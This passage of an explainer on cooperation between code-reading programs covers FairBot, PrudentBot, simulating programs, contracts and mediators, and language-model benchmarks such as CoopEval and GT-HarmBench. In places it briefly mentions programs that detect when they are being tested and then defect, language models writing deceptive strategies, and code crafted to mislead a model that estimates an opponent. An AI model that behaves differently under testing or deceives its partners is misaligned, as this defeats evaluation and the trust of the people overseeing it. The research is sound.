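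FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, which earns it 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which, before cooperating, also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against unconditional cooperators. Oesterheld isn't sure this is always wise, because a sophisticated opponent might choose at random between an unconditional cooperator and a program that checks how others treat unconditional cooperators.

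### Programs that simulate each other

It may be hard to prove anything about a complicated program, so Oesterheld studied programs that run each other instead. If two programs each run the other and copy its choice, every simulation starts another one and neither program ever acts. Oesterheld's program avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability ε and otherwise running the other program and copying its choice.

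With ε = 0.05, a program that meets its copy starts a chain of 19 nested simulations on average. The chain ends when a simulated program cooperates outright. Every program further up copies that choice, so both players cooperate.

Suppose Alice uses this program and Bob's cooperates with probability q. Hers then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. Her average payoff is

1 − ε + (1 + ε)q,

and Bob's is

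1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

If ε is below 1/2, Bob does best to cooperate with certainty, so two copies of the program are in equilibrium. But if he always defects and ε = 0.05, Alice averages 0.95 and he averages 1.1. The program therefore guarantees slightly less than the maximin payoff of 1, and a strict maximin player would reject it. Tit-for-tat has a similar weakness in its first round. A smaller ε brings the guarantee closer to 1 but makes the program take longer to run. At ε = 0.001, the average chain has 999 simulations.

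With three players, each program would simulate two others, each of which would simulate two more, so the simulations would multiply faster than they ended. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solved this by giving every program the same sequence of random numbers, which makes all the simulations stop at the same point. These programs can sustain the same range of payoffs as in the folk theorem. Without a shared sequence, one player may simulate a third player defecting while another simulates that player cooperating, so the two may fail to punish the defector together. Researchers haven't yet fully described what simulating programs can achieve in that case.

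### Seeing only part of the code

Oesterheld expects that players usually won't see each other's full source code, partly because they have secrets to protect. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program only a probability distribution over the programs the other might be. They prove that such information can be useless. Suppose each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the other player but acts differently, and that players don't randomize over programs. Then the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, which in the dilemma means mutual defection. For instance, testing Bob's program on sample cases won't deter him from defecting if the program can detect when it is being tested.

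A partial view also brings back the conflict between caution and cooperation. Suppose Bob's program can read Alice's. Alice is 90% sure that his program will cooperate if hers does, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that it always defects. Cooperating earns her 1.8 on average and defecting earns her 1. But if she judges by the worst program she considers possible, she will defect, even if she thinks that program very unlikely.

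Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations using eight programs, including FairBot, in which more successful programs became more common. With full transparency, all the populations they sampled ended up cooperating. With partial transparency, cooperation generally increased as programs had more information about each other. These results depend on which programs were available and on an assumption about the unsettled pairings.

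### Learning what code means

A serious objection to all these programs is that their authors build each one for a single game and write the cooperative action into its code. FairBot contains no payoffs and learns nothing, so if its author mixed up the two actions, two copies would defect against each other.

A robust learner can't rely on an author's knowledge of the game. It might see Bob's source code before each round, but at first the code would be a long string of symbols to it. The learner would have to learn from experience which strings belong to programs that reward cooperation. Kosoy considers learning what source code means an open problem. A solution could let a learner cooperate with a partner it had never met, whereas hagglers need many rounds with the same partner.

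Language models can partly substitute for formal proofs because they have already learned a lot about code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them to estimate what an opponent's program will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs that could read each other in repeated games. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative and others deceptive.

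A reader that relies on estimates is especially vulnerable to deception. If a model misclassifies 5% of defectors as cooperators, it averages 0.95 against defectors, about the same as the simulating program. But if an opponent writes code designed to mislead the model, the model's average payoff could fall almost to 0.

### Binding agreements

A contract can protect players who can't read each other's code. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that a player who defects alone must pay 2 to the other.

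| Dilemma with a contract | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Defect | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns 2 whatever the other player does, so the maximin payoff rises from 1 to 2 and a cautious player will cooperate. This works only if both players sign and someone can enforce the payment. Alice loses nothing by offering the contract, since it doesn't bind her unless Bob signs too.

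A mediator can help players cooperate without payments. Each player can delegate its decision to the mediator, which cooperates for both players if both delegate and defects for the one that delegated if only one does. Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it earns 2 instead of 1 if the other player also delegates. But both options guarantee only 1, so a maximin player has no reason to prefer delegating.

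Enforceable agreements can also help learners form alliances. In 2020, Edward Hughes and colleagues studied this in games where three or more players compete for a fixed total. In one game, each of three players has a chip and must either give it to another player or throw it away. The player with the most chips wins a prize of 1, and players who tie for first share it. If everyone throws their chip away, each gets 1/3. If Alice and Bob exchange chips while the third player throws theirs away, Alice and Bob get 1/2 each. But if Alice gives Bob her chip and he throws his away, he wins the whole prize.

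Alice and Bob therefore face a prisoner's dilemma. Simple reinforcement learners failed to form alliances, but succeeded when they could propose contracts to each other and the game enforced any contract both players had proposed.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared contracts and mediators with repeated play and reputation in *CoopEval*. They tested six language models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs and a version of the Traveler's Dilemma. Without any of these arrangements, the models consistently defected. Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation, while repeated play became much less effective when the models faced a variety of partners. Cooperation under these arrangements increased further when models that earned more became more common.

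### Language models in high-stakes stories

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, tested 15 language models on 1,535 scenarios based on risks from AI. Each scenario has the structure of one of six two-player games. In one, two rival states must each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each model chose an action for both players, seeing the situation from one player's side at a time. On average, the two choices led to the highest total payoff in 61% of scenarios.

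| Game | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 2% | 98% |
| Chicken | 77% | 36% | 92% |
| Battle of the sexes | 47% | 23% | 68% |
| Stag hunt | 57% | 20% | 85% |
| Coordination (any match is equally good) | 80% | 50% | 92% |
| No conflict | 100% | 96% | 100% |

Caution alone doesn't explain these choices. GPT-5.2 reached the cooperative outcome in only 31% of stag hunts, which could reflect caution, since a player who cooperates alone does badly. But the same is true in the dilemmas, where it reached the cooperative outcome 59% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash showed the opposite pattern, with 85% in the stag hunts and 18% in the dilemmas.

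Cobben and colleagues then gave six of the models extra text describing one of five arrangements: messages, contracts, penalties, side payments or a mediator. Without this text, these models reached the best outcome in 62% of scenarios. The mediator, who privately recommended an action to each player, raised this by 31 percentage points. Contracts raised it by only 3 points. In chicken, contracts increased crashes from 6% of cases to 38%, as models told that the other side would swerve often went straight. Messages increased crashes to 26%. An earlier version of the benchmark, from February 2026, had 2,009 scenarios, an overall rate of 62% and smaller gains of up to 18 points.

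The weak result for contracts doesn't necessarily conflict with Tewolde and colleagues' finding, because their contracts changed the payoffs, while a "contract" in GT-HarmBench fixed the players' actions. GT-HarmBench treated penalties and side payments as separate arrangements.

GT-HarmBench measures how models respond to a written prompt. The models received no payoffs and could not adjust to a partner, so the results don't show what models would learn from playing. Their choices also depended heavily on the wording. When the researchers removed the stories from the 490 dilemmas and showed only the payoffs, the models reached mutual defection, the equilibrium, about 91% of the time on average.

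The mediator, too, existed only in the text and could only make recommendations. If it told both players to cooperate in a real dilemma, each would still earn more by defecting, so a learner that experienced those payoffs might stop following the advice.
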